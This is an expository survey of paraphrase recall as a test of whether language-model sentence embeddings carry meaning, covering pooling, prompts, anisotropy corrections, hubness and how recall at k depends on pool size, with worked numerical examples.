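# Paraphrase recall as a test of whether language-model embeddings carry meaning

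## What the test measures and where it came from

Paraphrase recall tests sentence vectors, the lists of numbers that a language model produces from text. A researcher takes the vector of one sentence, ranks other sentences by how close their vectors are to it, and checks whether a sentence with the same meaning comes first or among the first few. The score is the share of searches that succeed. Researchers use the test to judge whether a model's vectors carry what a sentence means as well as which words it contains.

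### Vectors, closeness and paraphrases

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. A stack of layers then processes the text in sequence. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the tokens around it (in most current models, only the ones before it), so the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether the text has been about rivers or loans. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. *Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) examined four such models. In one of them, the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, each token has 29 hidden states, counting the starting vector, and each contains 3,072 numbers. An eight-token sentence therefore yields 232 vectors.

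Comparing whole sentences requires one vector per sentence, called a sentence embedding. Turning a layer's hidden states into this vector is called pooling. Godoy Ortiz does it in two ways, either averaging the states or keeping only the last token's. Developers train some models, called embedding models, specifically to give nearby vectors to texts with similar meanings. An ordinary language model is trained only to predict text, which doesn't directly require this, so whether its vectors are also arranged by meaning is an open question.

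The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two sentence embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where the numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two-number vectors, (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a cosine of 1, because only direction counts; (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8.

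The working definition of a paraphrase is a sentence that says nearly the same thing as another in different words or word order, but Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* that the field has no universally agreed definition. On a strict logical reading, paraphrases must have identical meanings. Bhagat and Hovy (2013), in *What Is a Paraphrase?*, side with the linguists who accept approximate sameness. They count both "their buses accommodate 40 students" and "their buses cram in 40 students" as paraphrases of "their buses seat 40 students", although "cram in" adds a complaint. They even pair "Google is in talks to buy YouTube" with "Google bought YouTube". A test built on pairs like that would penalize a model for representing the two sentences differently, even though their meanings differ.

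Paraphrases are useful as test material because sentences can differ in wording but not in meaning, or the reverse. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives the pair "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which mean the same but have no words in common. Conversely, removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice but leaves every other word in place.

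### Two demands on the vector

The test is based on the idea that if a vector holds a sentence's meaning, two sentences with the same meaning should have vectors that lie close together, even if their wording differs. Schwenk and Douze (2017), in *Learning Joint Multilingual Sentence Representations with Neural Machine Translation*, list this "semantic closeness" among the properties they want from a sentence embedding.

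That sentence contains two requirements. The vector should stay roughly the same when only the wording changes (invariance), and it should change when the meaning does (sensitivity). Invariance alone is trivial to achieve. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) observes that a model that gives every text the same vector is perfectly invariant and useless. The closeness of paraphrases is therefore informative only if sentences with different meanings lie farther apart.

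The same paper turns the two demands into quantities. For a sentence $x$ with embedding $E(x)$, take a set of rewordings that keep its meaning and a set of edits that change it. Then

$$R_{\text{inv}}^2 = \max_{\text{rewordings } x'} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2, \qquad R_{\text{sig}}^2 = \min_{\text{changed } x'} \|E(x') - E(x)\|^2$$

$R_{\text{inv}}$ is the distance from the original sentence to its farthest rewording, and $R_{\text{sig}}$ is the distance to the nearest sentence with a changed meaning. If $R_{\text{sig}}^2 - R_{\text{inv}}^2$ is positive, every rewording lies closer to the original than every meaning-changing edit does. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so ranking by distance and ranking by cosine give the same order. A positive gap therefore guarantees that any one of those rewordings would rank above all of those edits in a paraphrase-recall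 search.

Two widely used embedding models often failed to produce that gap on short texts. The researchers took 209 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and had GPT-5 write 25 rewordings and 15 meaning-changing edits of each. The gap was positive for 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and for 20% with the open model all-mpnet-base-v2. But on 64 paragraphs of around 110 tokens, it was positive for all 64 with the first model and for 63 with the second. The researchers' explanation is that a short question with one word changed still looks much like the original, while a thorough rewording does not. The criterion is strict, since one stray rewording out of 25 is enough for a question to fail, so the 30% is not a recall score. The result is still relevant to most paraphrase tests, because they use single sentences, which are closer in length to the questions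 than to the paragraphs.

Some evaluations focus on one demand. *PTEB* (2025), for instance, stress-tests invariance by having a language model reword the inputs of existing benchmarks and scoring embedding models on the reworded versions. Paraphrase recall tests both demands, and the weight of each depends on which wrong candidates the researcher includes.

### One query and four candidates

The table shows this dependence in a small example. The query is the sentence whose paraphrase the researcher wants to find, and the candidate pool is the set of sentences ranked against it. A distractor is any candidate that is not a paraphrase of the query. In this example, the query is "The snake bites the tiger." The paraphrase and the near miss come from *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), while the other two sentences and all four similarities are invented.

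| Candidate | Relation to the query | Cosine similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A tiger is being bitten by a serpent. | Paraphrase | 0.81 |
| The bank raised its interest rates. | Unrelated distractor | 0.12 |
| Tigers hunt mostly at night. | Same-topic distractor | 0.55 |
| The tiger bites the snake. | Near-miss distractor | 0.94 |

With these numbers, the near miss ranks above the paraphrase. It has exactly the query's words in a different order, while the paraphrase shares only "tiger" with the query. A researcher who saw this on many queries would conclude that the vectors reflect vocabulary but do not reliably reflect who bites whom.

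If the sentence about interest rates came first, closeness in this space would seem to depend on something other than content, perhaps sentence length. If the sentence about tigers hunting at night came first, that would suggest that the vector captures the subject matter but not the event. For the paraphrase to come first, the model would have to place "serpent" near "snake", keep the paraphrase close to the query despite the switch from active to passive, and place the swapped sentence farther away. One would expect this from a vector that holds meaning, but a single query is weak evidence because a random ranking puts the paraphrase first one time in four.

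Removing the near miss from the pool moves the paraphrase up to first place, so the search counts as a success even though the model is unchanged. The smaller pool still tests whether the vector distinguishes a snake biting a tiger from a bank raising its rates, but no longer tests whether it distinguishes a snake biting a tiger from a tiger biting a snake.

The scoring rule, recall at k, counts a search as successful if the paraphrase is among the k closest candidates, so the four-sentence search above fails at k = 1 and succeeds at k = 2.

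### Why researchers rank candidates

An older and more obvious way to test a model on paraphrases is to show it two sentences and ask whether they are paraphrases of each other. This was the standard task for years, and *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (2020) described its flaws. The experiments used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, further trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora. BERT took both sentences as input, joined into one text, and returned a paraphrase score. It did well by the usual standard, labeling 90% of the pairs correctly.

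The researchers then ran some checks that should be trivial to pass. When they swapped the order of the two sentences in each pair, 3.7% of the labels flipped, and 8.5% flipped on a corpus of news sentences. When they paired each Quora question with itself, BERT called 2.4% of these identical pairs non-paraphrases. It also scored more than 30% of the true paraphrase pairs higher than the first question paired with itself. A model that compared word counts made none of the order or identity errors, though its accuracy on the Quora pairs was only 65%. The paper's most surprising claim, that unrelated sentences can outscore identical ones, holds less widely. About 1% of the ordinary Quora non-paraphrases did so, compared with 43% of pairs that other researchers had built by swapping words.

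Part of this criticism doesn't apply to sentence embeddings. The order and identity errors cannot arise because paraphrase recall computes each vector separately, cosine similarity is the same in either direction, and a sentence always has a cosine of 1 with itself. The criticism of the yes-or-no format does apply. People who search for paraphrases usually have one sentence and want the best match among many, and a label on an isolated pair doesn't show which of two good matches is better. Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, showed how coarse such labels are. They took models that scored above 90% on a standard test and added generated words to one sentence of each paraphrase pair, giving it content the other lacked. Accuracy fell steeply with five added words and recovered substantially only after about twenty.

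A yes-or-no test on embeddings also needs a cutoff, and there is no natural place to put one. In many language models the hidden states lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated sentences can have high cosines, and a score such as 0.81 is hard to interpret on its own. Ranking needs no cutoff because it compares candidates only with one another, inside the same model. However, it ignores how far the top candidate is ahead of the others.

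### Ranking and human similarity ratings

The main alternative to ranking is the semantic textual similarity test, in which people rate sentence pairs from 0, for different topics, to 5, for complete equivalence. A researcher computes the cosine for each pair, then correlates the cosines with the ratings. A high correlation means that the model orders the pairs roughly as people do.

Correlating well with human similarity ratings is different from finding a paraphrase, because a model's scores must show whether sentences *a* and *b* are more alike than *c* and *d*, four sentences that may be unrelated. A retrieval test always compares the similarity of *a* and *b* with that of *a* and *c*. Wang, Kuo and Li (2022) argue in *Just Rank* that this second kind of judgement is easier for people to make and closer to what most uses of embeddings require. Some rating guidelines give a 2 to a pair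 that "share some details" and a 1 to a pair on the same topic, and it is hard to see why a good embedding's scores must reflect that distinction. The human ratings are also not fully reliable. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) cites earlier work in which people disagreed substantially about how similar two sentences were.

Wang and colleagues also found that the correlation can improve without the vectors becoming more useful. Whitening, which spreads vectors more evenly in all directions, raised the correlation for averaged BERT vectors from 47 to 72 on a scale of 100. It lowered accuracy from 85% to 80% on a task of recognising whether film reviews are positive. The gain in correlation came mainly from pairs that people had rated dissimilar.

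Their replacement, EvalRank, is very nearly paraphrase recall. It takes the quarter of sentence pairs that people rated most similar and checks how high each sentence's partner ranks among some 25,000 others. In a trial on word vectors, this ranking score predicted a model's results better than nine sets of word-similarity ratings did on all but one of ten practical tasks. That is good evidence that ranking measures something useful, though being useful for sorting reviews or questions is not the same as carrying meaning.

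### Origins

The idea of arranging vectors by paraphrase was a training method before it was a common test. Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, trained models on about three million phrase pairs from a paraphrase database. For a phrase $x_1$, its paraphrase $x_2$ and an unrelated phrase $t_1$, the training penalised the model by

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta - \cos(x_1, x_2) + \cos(x_1, t_1)\bigr)$$

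where each cosine is between the phrases' vectors. The penalty vanishes once the paraphrase is closer than the unrelated phrase by a margin $\delta$. Query, paraphrase and distractor are all there already. The researchers nonetheless judged the results by correlation with human ratings, and the model that did best across unfamiliar kinds of text simply averaged word vectors. It beat a network that read words in order by 16.5 points of correlation. An average ignores order altogether, so this model would give "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" the same vector, with a cosine of exactly 1.

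Retrieval tests came from work on machine translation. Schwenk and Douze wanted sentence vectors that did not depend on language, and reasoned that a sentence and its translations have only their meaning in common. They took United Nations texts in six languages, searched for the nearest vector to each sentence among all the sentences in another language, and counted an error whenever it did not belong to the reference translation. The test requires only translated text, with no human ratings, and it scales easily. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) extended it to 112 languages, with up to 1,000 sentence pairs for each. A sentence and its translation usually share few words apart from names and numbers, which gives translation search a clear advantage over paraphrase search within a language.

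Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, returned to searching within a single language. They trained a range of translation systems to find out whether the systems that translated better also represented meaning better. One of their measures took groups of English sentences with the same source, such as captions of one photograph, and counted how often a sentence's nearest neighbour came from its own group. The success rate ranged from nearly perfect on one collection to about a quarter at best on the other. On most of their measures, the systems with higher translation scores had poorer sentence vectors.

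These early tests used vectors from systems trained on paraphrases or translations. Researchers now run the same kind of search on the hidden states of general-purpose language models. Godoy Ortiz runs the search across languages, with 40 candidates per query, so a random ranking would put the right sentence first 2.5% of the time.

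## Turning a model's hidden states into one vector per sentence

A general-purpose language model produces a hidden state for every token but no sentence embedding, so a researcher has to build one before running paraphrase recall. The researcher picks a layer, decides which of its hidden states to use and how to combine them, may put an instruction before the sentence, and may adjust the finished vectors before comparing them. Each of these choices can change the score even though the model stays the same.

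### Mean, last token and concatenation

Take a sentence of $T$ tokens and let $h_t$ be the hidden state of token $t$ at the chosen layer. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compare the two usual pooling rules, the mean and the last token:

$$h^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t, \qquad h^{\text{last}} = h_T$$

Another option is to concatenate the last $N$ hidden states, which means laying them end to end to form a vector $N$ times as long:

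$$h^{\text{concat}} = [\,h_{T-N+1};\ \dots;\ h_T\,]$$

Every sentence needs the same $N$ so that the vectors have the same length. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) therefore set $N$ to the number of tokens in their shortest sentence, which was three for their paraphrases.

Taking the last token's hidden state and averaging the states of all tokens give different results because most current models process text from left to right. In "The snake bites the tiger", the hidden state for "snake" depends only on "The snake", so it is the same as in "The snake sleeps". Only the final token's state can reflect the whole sentence, which is the reason *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) gives for treating it as a summary. The mean combines that state with earlier ones that reflect only part of the sentence.

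The last token's state also has a weakness, because training shapes it to predict the next token. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two sentences, one ending with a CEO saying a merger deal was "done" and the other with a surgeon saying the same of an operation. Just before "done", the model predicts much the same continuation in both, so the two states may be close together even though the sentences are about different things. Punctuation can also make vectors similar. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) compared translations after dropping the last two tokens of every sentence, because these were consistently punctuation marks and made the vectors similar for trivial reasons.

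Averaging hidden states ignores their order, just as averaging word vectors does. Suppose one two-word sentence has the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has the same vectors in reverse. Both average to (0.5, 0.5), so their cosine is 1. Concatenated, they become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with a cosine of 0. Averaging works better when the reordering is harmless, as with "With care, she opened the box" and "She opened the box with care", but worse when it changes the meaning, as with the snake and the tiger. In practice, the average keeps some trace of word order because each hidden state already reflects the words before it.

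Acevedo and colleagues compared concatenating hidden states with averaging them in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using about 2,000 short English sentences. Their similarity score is 0 when a sentence's neighbours don't help predict its partner's neighbours, and 1 when the nearest neighbours always correspond. For partners with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, concatenation scored above 0.7 at every layer, and averaging scored lower. For paraphrases, averaging scored higher. The researchers attribute this to their paraphrases presenting the same content in a different order, which makes it helpful to discard position.

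The number of tokens in the average matters too. For paraphrase recall, Acevedo and colleagues averaged only the last three. One of their pairs is "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". If each word is one token, the two averages cover "observe the rules" and "followed with care", which have no word in common. With three-token averages, the right paraphrase was among the top three for 85% of queries in DeepSeek-V3, 91% in the much smaller Qwen2-7b and 55% in Gemma3-12b, each at its best layer. Three tokens may be a poor summary of a sentence in Gemma, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it represents meaning worse. In their earlier work on English and Italian translations, averaging more tokens steadily improved the match in DeepSeek-V3's deep layers, and the last token alone did worse than several together.

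### How much the pooling rule matters

Zhang and colleagues compared several rules on the same two models without further training. The table gives the correlation with human similarity ratings on one standard dataset, and the average score over 14 tasks such as search, clustering and classification. All scores are on a scale of 100.

| Sentence vector | Llama 2 (7B), similarity | Llama 2 (7B), 14 tasks | Qwen3 (8B), similarity | Qwen3 (8B), 14 tasks |
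|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 45.7 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 23.9 |
| Weighted mean | 58.0 | 40.5 | 34.1 | 28.0 |
| Last token after a one-word prompt | 75.3 | 43.6 | 67.8 | 41.8 |
| Mean over a repeated sentence | 71.9 | 46.5 | not tested | not tested |

The first two rows differ only in pooling, and the weighted mean, which counts later tokens more heavily, does better in every column. But averaging is not always better. When Zhang and colleagues took plain averages of hidden states over selected layers, Llama 2's similarity score was 12.3, compared with 45.7 for the last token. One possible reason is that some hidden states contain a few very large entries that dominate an unweighted average. Acevedo and colleagues guard against this by clipping extreme values.

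Other comparisons from 2026 also favour averaging, by varying amounts. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a sentence lies closer to its paraphrase than to a similarly worded sentence with a different meaning. Averaging was clearly better when the non-paraphrase named a different person or place. When the non-paraphrase changed or swapped objects, attributes or relations, using the last token's hidden state often worked about as well. This fits the argument about word order, although only some of those sentences were swaps.

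*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 19 pooling rules, three models and 17 properties of text, such as an academic tone or hedging. It measured how well a trained linear probe could separate passages with a property from passages without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best rule averaged 0.780 and the last token 0.764. The gap between these averages is small partly because they include six properties that nearly every rule detected easily. On properties of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113. The ranking of the rules may not carry over to paraphrase recall on single sentences, because most of the passages had 300 to 500 tokens and because a probe can learn to ignore irrelevant parts of a vector, which cosine similarity cannot do.

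The best rule can change between similar tasks on the same kind of text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* looked for environmental, social and governance content in text. The last token worked best for environmental content. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value across all tokens at each position in the vector, worked best for social and governance content.

### Prompts and instructions

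The methods in the last two rows of the table change the text rather than the arithmetic. In a left-to-right model, every token of the sentence comes after the prefix, so a prefix can alter all of the sentence's hidden states. The one-word prompt wraps the sentence in a template that ends with "means in one word:" and uses the hidden state of the final token. The model uses that state to predict a one-word summary, so two sentences count as similar if the model would summarise them in similar words. This raised Llama 2's similarity score by almost 30 points but lowered its score on ArguAna, one of the search tasks, from 14.2 to 11.7. The prompt could also fail on a near miss, since "attack" summarises the snake biting the tiger and the tiger biting the snake equally well.

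Repeating the sentence compensates for the model's left-to-right processing. The model receives the sentence twice, and the researcher averages only the hidden states of the second copy. Even the first word of that copy follows a complete copy of the sentence, so its hidden state can reflect words that come later in the sentence.

Prefixes affect the last token's hidden state more than the mean of the hidden states. Rizwan and colleagues ran the 12-billion-parameter, instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with several prefixes and compared how its success rate varied across layers. The curves for different prefixes almost coincided when the states were averaged (correlation 0.993), but less so with the last token (0.78), where they differed most in the second half of the network.

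Developers train many embedding models to accept an instruction along with the query, because the right match depends on the task. For a question, it could be an answer, a translation or another wording of the question. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested whether eight such models follow their instructions. They used about 50 instructions, including irrelevant ones and a string of random keystrokes. One task was to find the answer to a science question, and another was to find the translation of an English sentence into one of eight languages. They then had GPT-5.4-mini paraphrase every query and added the paraphrases to the candidate pool as distractors. A model that follows the instruction should pass over the paraphrase and choose the answer or the translation.

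Most of the models scored much lower once paraphrases were added. In translation search, all but one of the eight models ranked the right sentence first at least 97% of the time with their best instruction. With the paraphrases added, two models stayed above 95%, and the other six fell to between 25% and 67%. On the science questions, the best model scored only 21% before the paraphrases were added, and no model scored above 6% afterward.

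A follow-up experiment shows that the paraphrases, not just the larger pool, caused the trouble. It used Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to find the paragraph that answers a question from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The researchers also trained a version of the model on examples in which the paraphrase was sometimes the wrong choice. The table gives the share of questions for which the right paragraph ranked first.

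| Added to the pool | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.724 | 0.706 |
| Other questions | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| Paraphrases of the queries | 0.014 | 0.470 |

Myntti and colleagues report that the original model typically chose the paraphrase, which would have been the correct choice in a paraphrase-recall test. The 0.014 therefore corresponds to what would be an excellent score on that test. Conversely, an embedding model that follows instructions could get a poor paraphrase-recall score because its prefix asked for answers.

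### Crowded vectors

Many models' hidden states lie in a narrow cone. This is a case of anisotropy, the crowding of vectors around one direction. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is an extreme case. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) compared 2,000 randomly chosen GPT-2 vectors and found an average cosine of 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose steps just below 1 are about 0.004, so many of these cosines would round to the same value. Acevedo and colleagues convert to a finer format before computing distances.

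Much of the crowding comes from a component that all the vectors share. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, write each embedding as $e = \tilde e + \mu$, where $\mu$ is the model's average embedding and $\tilde e$ is the part that distinguishes the sentence from others. If all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine between two randomly chosen sentences is $\|\mu\|^2$. In five models they examined closely, $\|\mu\|$ ranged from 0.19 to 0.85, giving average cosines from 0.04 to 0.72.

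*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that rankings become nearly random if all cosines exceed 0.7. That doesn't follow, because adding the same amount to every cosine leaves the ranking as it was. The real problem is that the common component adds different amounts for different candidates. For a query $q$ and a candidate $c$, both of length 1,

$$q \cdot c = \tilde q \cdot \tilde c + \tilde q \cdot \mu + \tilde c \cdot \mu + \|\mu\|^2$$

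The second and fourth terms are the same for every candidate. The third gives a higher score to candidates with a larger component along the average vector, whatever the query is.

Ren and colleagues test two corrections. One subtracts the mean. The other removes only the part of each embedding that points along the mean's direction. With $r$ for what remains, the two are

$$r = e-\mu \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = e-\frac{e\cdot\mu}{\|\mu\|^2}\,\mu$$

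Both then divide $r$ by its own length, so that the corrected embedding again has length 1.

Subtracting the mean can change which sentence ranks closest to the query. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose the average vector over a large sample of sentences is (10, 0).

| Sentence | Original vector | Cosine with query | After subtracting the mean | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
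| Query | (11, 1) | | (1, 1) | |
| Paraphrase | (12, 2) | 0.9972 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| Distractor | (9, 1) | 0.9998 | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Before the correction, the query, paraphrase and distractor vectors point in almost the same direction, and the distractor is slightly closer to the query than the paraphrase is. After the correction, the paraphrase points in exactly the same direction as the query, and the distractor is at a right angle to both. But the subtraction doesn't inherently favour paraphrases. If the paraphrase and distractor labels had been swapped, it would have turned a correct search result into an incorrect one.

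Whether centring helps therefore has to be tested. Ren and colleagues tried both corrections on 38 embedding models. Removing the mean's direction clearly improved search for 22, made it worse for four and had no clear effect for the rest. These results probably overstate the benefit for embedding models in general, because the researchers deliberately added models with a large $\|\mu\|$, and five models from one developer accounted for about four-fifths of the total gain. Raw hidden states can be far more crowded than trained embeddings, so they may benefit more from the correction.

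Whitening goes further and evens out the spread in every direction. With $\mu$ as the mean and $UDU^{T}$ as the eigendecomposition of the vectors' covariance matrix, the whitened vector is

$$\tilde h = D^{-1/2}\,U^{T}(h-\mu)$$

The formula centres the vectors, rotates them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, this brought the average cosine to between 0.001 and 0.040 for all seven models, including GPT-2. However, spacing vectors evenly doesn't necessarily improve search. Ren and colleagues tried full whitening on five models, and it lowered the average task score of each by 0.6 to 5.2 points. They suggest that some of the unevenness is useful structure. Whitening also needs a lot of data. With 2,000 sentences and 4,096-number vectors, the covariance matrix has directions with no variance,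 where the formula would divide by zero.

### Hubs and the margin score

The bonus for leaning toward the average leads to hubness. A few candidates, the hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many queries, while others almost never appear. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes this as a general effect of having many dimensions, not something particular to certain datasets.

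Pooling can worsen the tendency of a few passages to fill many queries' results. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages and kept the top ten for each query. When the embedding was the state of a single special token, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in any list. About 30% would have been missing even if no passage appeared twice, because the lists have only 69,800 places. Instead, about 2,550 passages filled all of those places, appearing an average of 27 times each.

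Hubs are especially harmful in paraphrase recall because each candidate is normally the right answer to only one query. A hub that ranks first for 50 queries is then wrong for at least 49 of them.

Translation search has a standard remedy, the margin score of Artetxe and Schwenk, which compares a pair's cosine with how close each sentence is to its neighbours in general:

$$\text{margin}(x,y) = \frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\bar c_k(x) + \bar c_k(y)\bigr)}$$

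Here $\bar c_k(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its $k$ nearest neighbours among the candidates, and $\bar c_k(y)$ is the same for $y$ among the queries. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.90 with a hub and 0.86 with its paraphrase, and the neighbour averages are 0.80 for the query, 0.88 for the hub and 0.70 for the paraphrase. The hub scores 0.90/0.84 = 1.07 and the paraphrase scores 0.86/0.75 = 1.15, so the paraphrase ranks above the hub.

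*Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) notes that rescaling methods, a family that includes the margin score, work better than centring for searches between images and text. The drawback of rescaling is that a pair's score depends on which other sentences are present. The name "margin score" can also mislead, because its "absolute" version ignores the neighbours and is just the cosine. Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023) use that version for their translation-search test in *xSIM++*.

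### What to report

A recall figure is hard to interpret or reproduce without the settings used to compute it. Acevedo and colleagues found 85% recall with DeepSeek-V3 using the settings below.

| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Layer | The one with the highest recall |
| Tokens and pooling | Mean of the last three tokens |
| Extreme values | Clipped at the 5th and 95th percentiles |
| Centring | One mean subtracted from the queries, another from the paraphrases |
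| Closeness | Cosine similarity |

Using separate means for the original sentences and the machine-written paraphrases cancels any general difference in style between them, which a single mean would leave in place. A complete report would give the exact prefix or say that there was none. It would also state whether final punctuation counts as a token, which sentences the means were computed from, and whether any whitening or margin score was applied before the ranking.

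## Computing recall at k, and why the size of the pool matters

Once every candidate has a similarity to the query, the researcher sorts the pool by similarity and notes the paraphrase's position, called its rank. The usual scores all summarize these ranks. A rank means little without the size of the pool, since fifth place is mediocre among ten candidates but excellent among a million. Recall also means little without the pool size, and changing that size can even reverse which of two models scores higher.

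### Recall at k and related scores

Suppose there are $Q$ queries with one correct paraphrase each, and let $r_i$ be the rank of the paraphrase for query $i$. Then

$$\text{recall at } k = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If five queries give the ranks 1, 1, 2, 7 and 40, recall at 1 is 0.4 and recall at 10 is 0.8. Papers also use other names for these scores. Rendle (2019), in *Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling*, notes that with one correct item, recall at 1 is the same as accuracy.

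A random ranking is equally likely to put the paraphrase in any of the $C$ positions, so the chance level of recall at $k$ is $k/C$. With Godoy Ortiz's 40 candidates, the chance level rises from 2.5% at $k=1$ to 25% at $k=10$.

Median rank and mean reciprocal rank are also common summaries. The median rank for the five queries above is 2. The mean reciprocal rank averages $1/r_i$, so first place counts 1 and second place 1/2. For the same queries it is 0.53. Ranking 40 candidates at random gives a median rank of about 20 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.11.

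A reader can use the mean reciprocal rank to estimate a missing recall figure. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Continuous and Discrete Spaces*, searched for matching Quora questions with several embedding models. For SimCSE, one of these models, they report a recall at 10 of 89.3% and a mean reciprocal rank of 79.8 on a scale of 100, counting ranks below ten as zero. They don't report recall at 1, but if each question had one correct match, it must lie between 70% and 79%. It would be about 70% if all the top-ten matches that didn't come first came second, and about 79% if they all came tenth.

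### When a query has several paraphrases

When a query has several correct paraphrases, "recall at k" can mean two things. One version counts the query as a success if at least one paraphrase is in the top $k$. The other gives the share of the query's paraphrases that are in the top $k$. If a query has four paraphrases and one of them is in the top ten, the first version scores 1 and the second 0.25. At $k=1$, even a perfect model scores at most 0.25 on this query under the second version.

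Cífka and Bojar used the first version at $k=1$ when they counted how often a sentence's nearest neighbour came from its own group. The chance level then depends on group size. Each of their 25,000 photo captions had four correct matches, so a random neighbour would be right 0.016% of the time. In their other collection, each of 102,000 sentences had 499 correct matches, so the chance level was about 0.5%, roughly 30 times higher. The share-found version has a chance level of $k/C$ regardless of the number of paraphrases.

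Some papers use both versions under the same name. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests queries that each have two correct documents. Its recall at 1 counts a query as a success if either document ranks first, while its recall at 2 and at 5 is the fraction of the two documents that appear in the top 2 or top 5 results. Recall at 2 can therefore be lower than recall at 1, which could not happen under a single definition.

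If a paper doesn't define recall, its mean reciprocal rank can sometimes show which definition it uses, because mean reciprocal rank can never exceed at-least-one recall at the same cutoff. In *Skills Know Their Neighbors*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how well embedding models find the right entries in a library of 26,262 "skills", which are written instructions for AI agents. One model had a mean reciprocal rank at 3 of 48.9 and a recall at 3 of 47.5%, so recall in this paper must mean the share of right entries found.

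### Why recall falls as the pool grows

Return to one correct paraphrase per query. For a given query, let $U$ be the probability that a randomly chosen distractor is less similar to the query than the paraphrase is. The paraphrase comes first only if it beats every distractor. If the researcher draws $N$ distractors independently, the probability of this is $U \times U \times \dots \times U = U^N$. Averaging over queries gives

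$$\text{expected recall at } 1 = \mathbb{E}[U^N]$$

where the pool has $C = N+1$ candidates. For the top $k$, the paraphrase can afford to lose to as many as $k-1$ distractors. The number it loses to follows a binomial distribution, so

$$\text{expected recall at } k = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{N}{j}(1-U)^j\,U^{N-j}\right]$$

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, proved an equivalent result for systems that assign an input to one of many classes. Paraphrase recall fits their setting if each candidate counts as a class. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, trace the formula to a 2008 study that tried to use a scan of a person's brain activity to identify what they had been shown.

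The formula requires that a candidate's score not depend on which other candidates are in the pool. Plain cosine similarity meets this condition, but the margin score doesn't, and neither does centring if the researcher computes the mean from the pool.

With a single distractor, the formula reduces to $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the average share of distractors that the paraphrase outranks. This is also called the area under the ROC curve. The triplet success rate is similar but slightly stricter, since it also requires the paraphrase to be closer to the query than to the distractor.

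### Two models that change places

In an invented example, model A ranks the paraphrase above 99% of distractors for every query. Model B ranks it above 99.99% of them for half the queries and above only 90% for the other half.

| Candidates | Recall at 1, A | Recall at 1, B | Recall at 10, A | Recall at 10, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
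| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Model A's recall at 1 is far higher than model B's with ten candidates, but it is almost zero with 1,000. The two are equal at about 70 distractors. With model A, one distractor in a hundred ranks above the paraphrase on every query. A pool with nine distractors rarely contains one of these, but a pool with 999 contains about ten. Model B already fails on most of the queries in its bad half by the time the pool reaches 100, and its recall on the good half barely falls as the pool grows.

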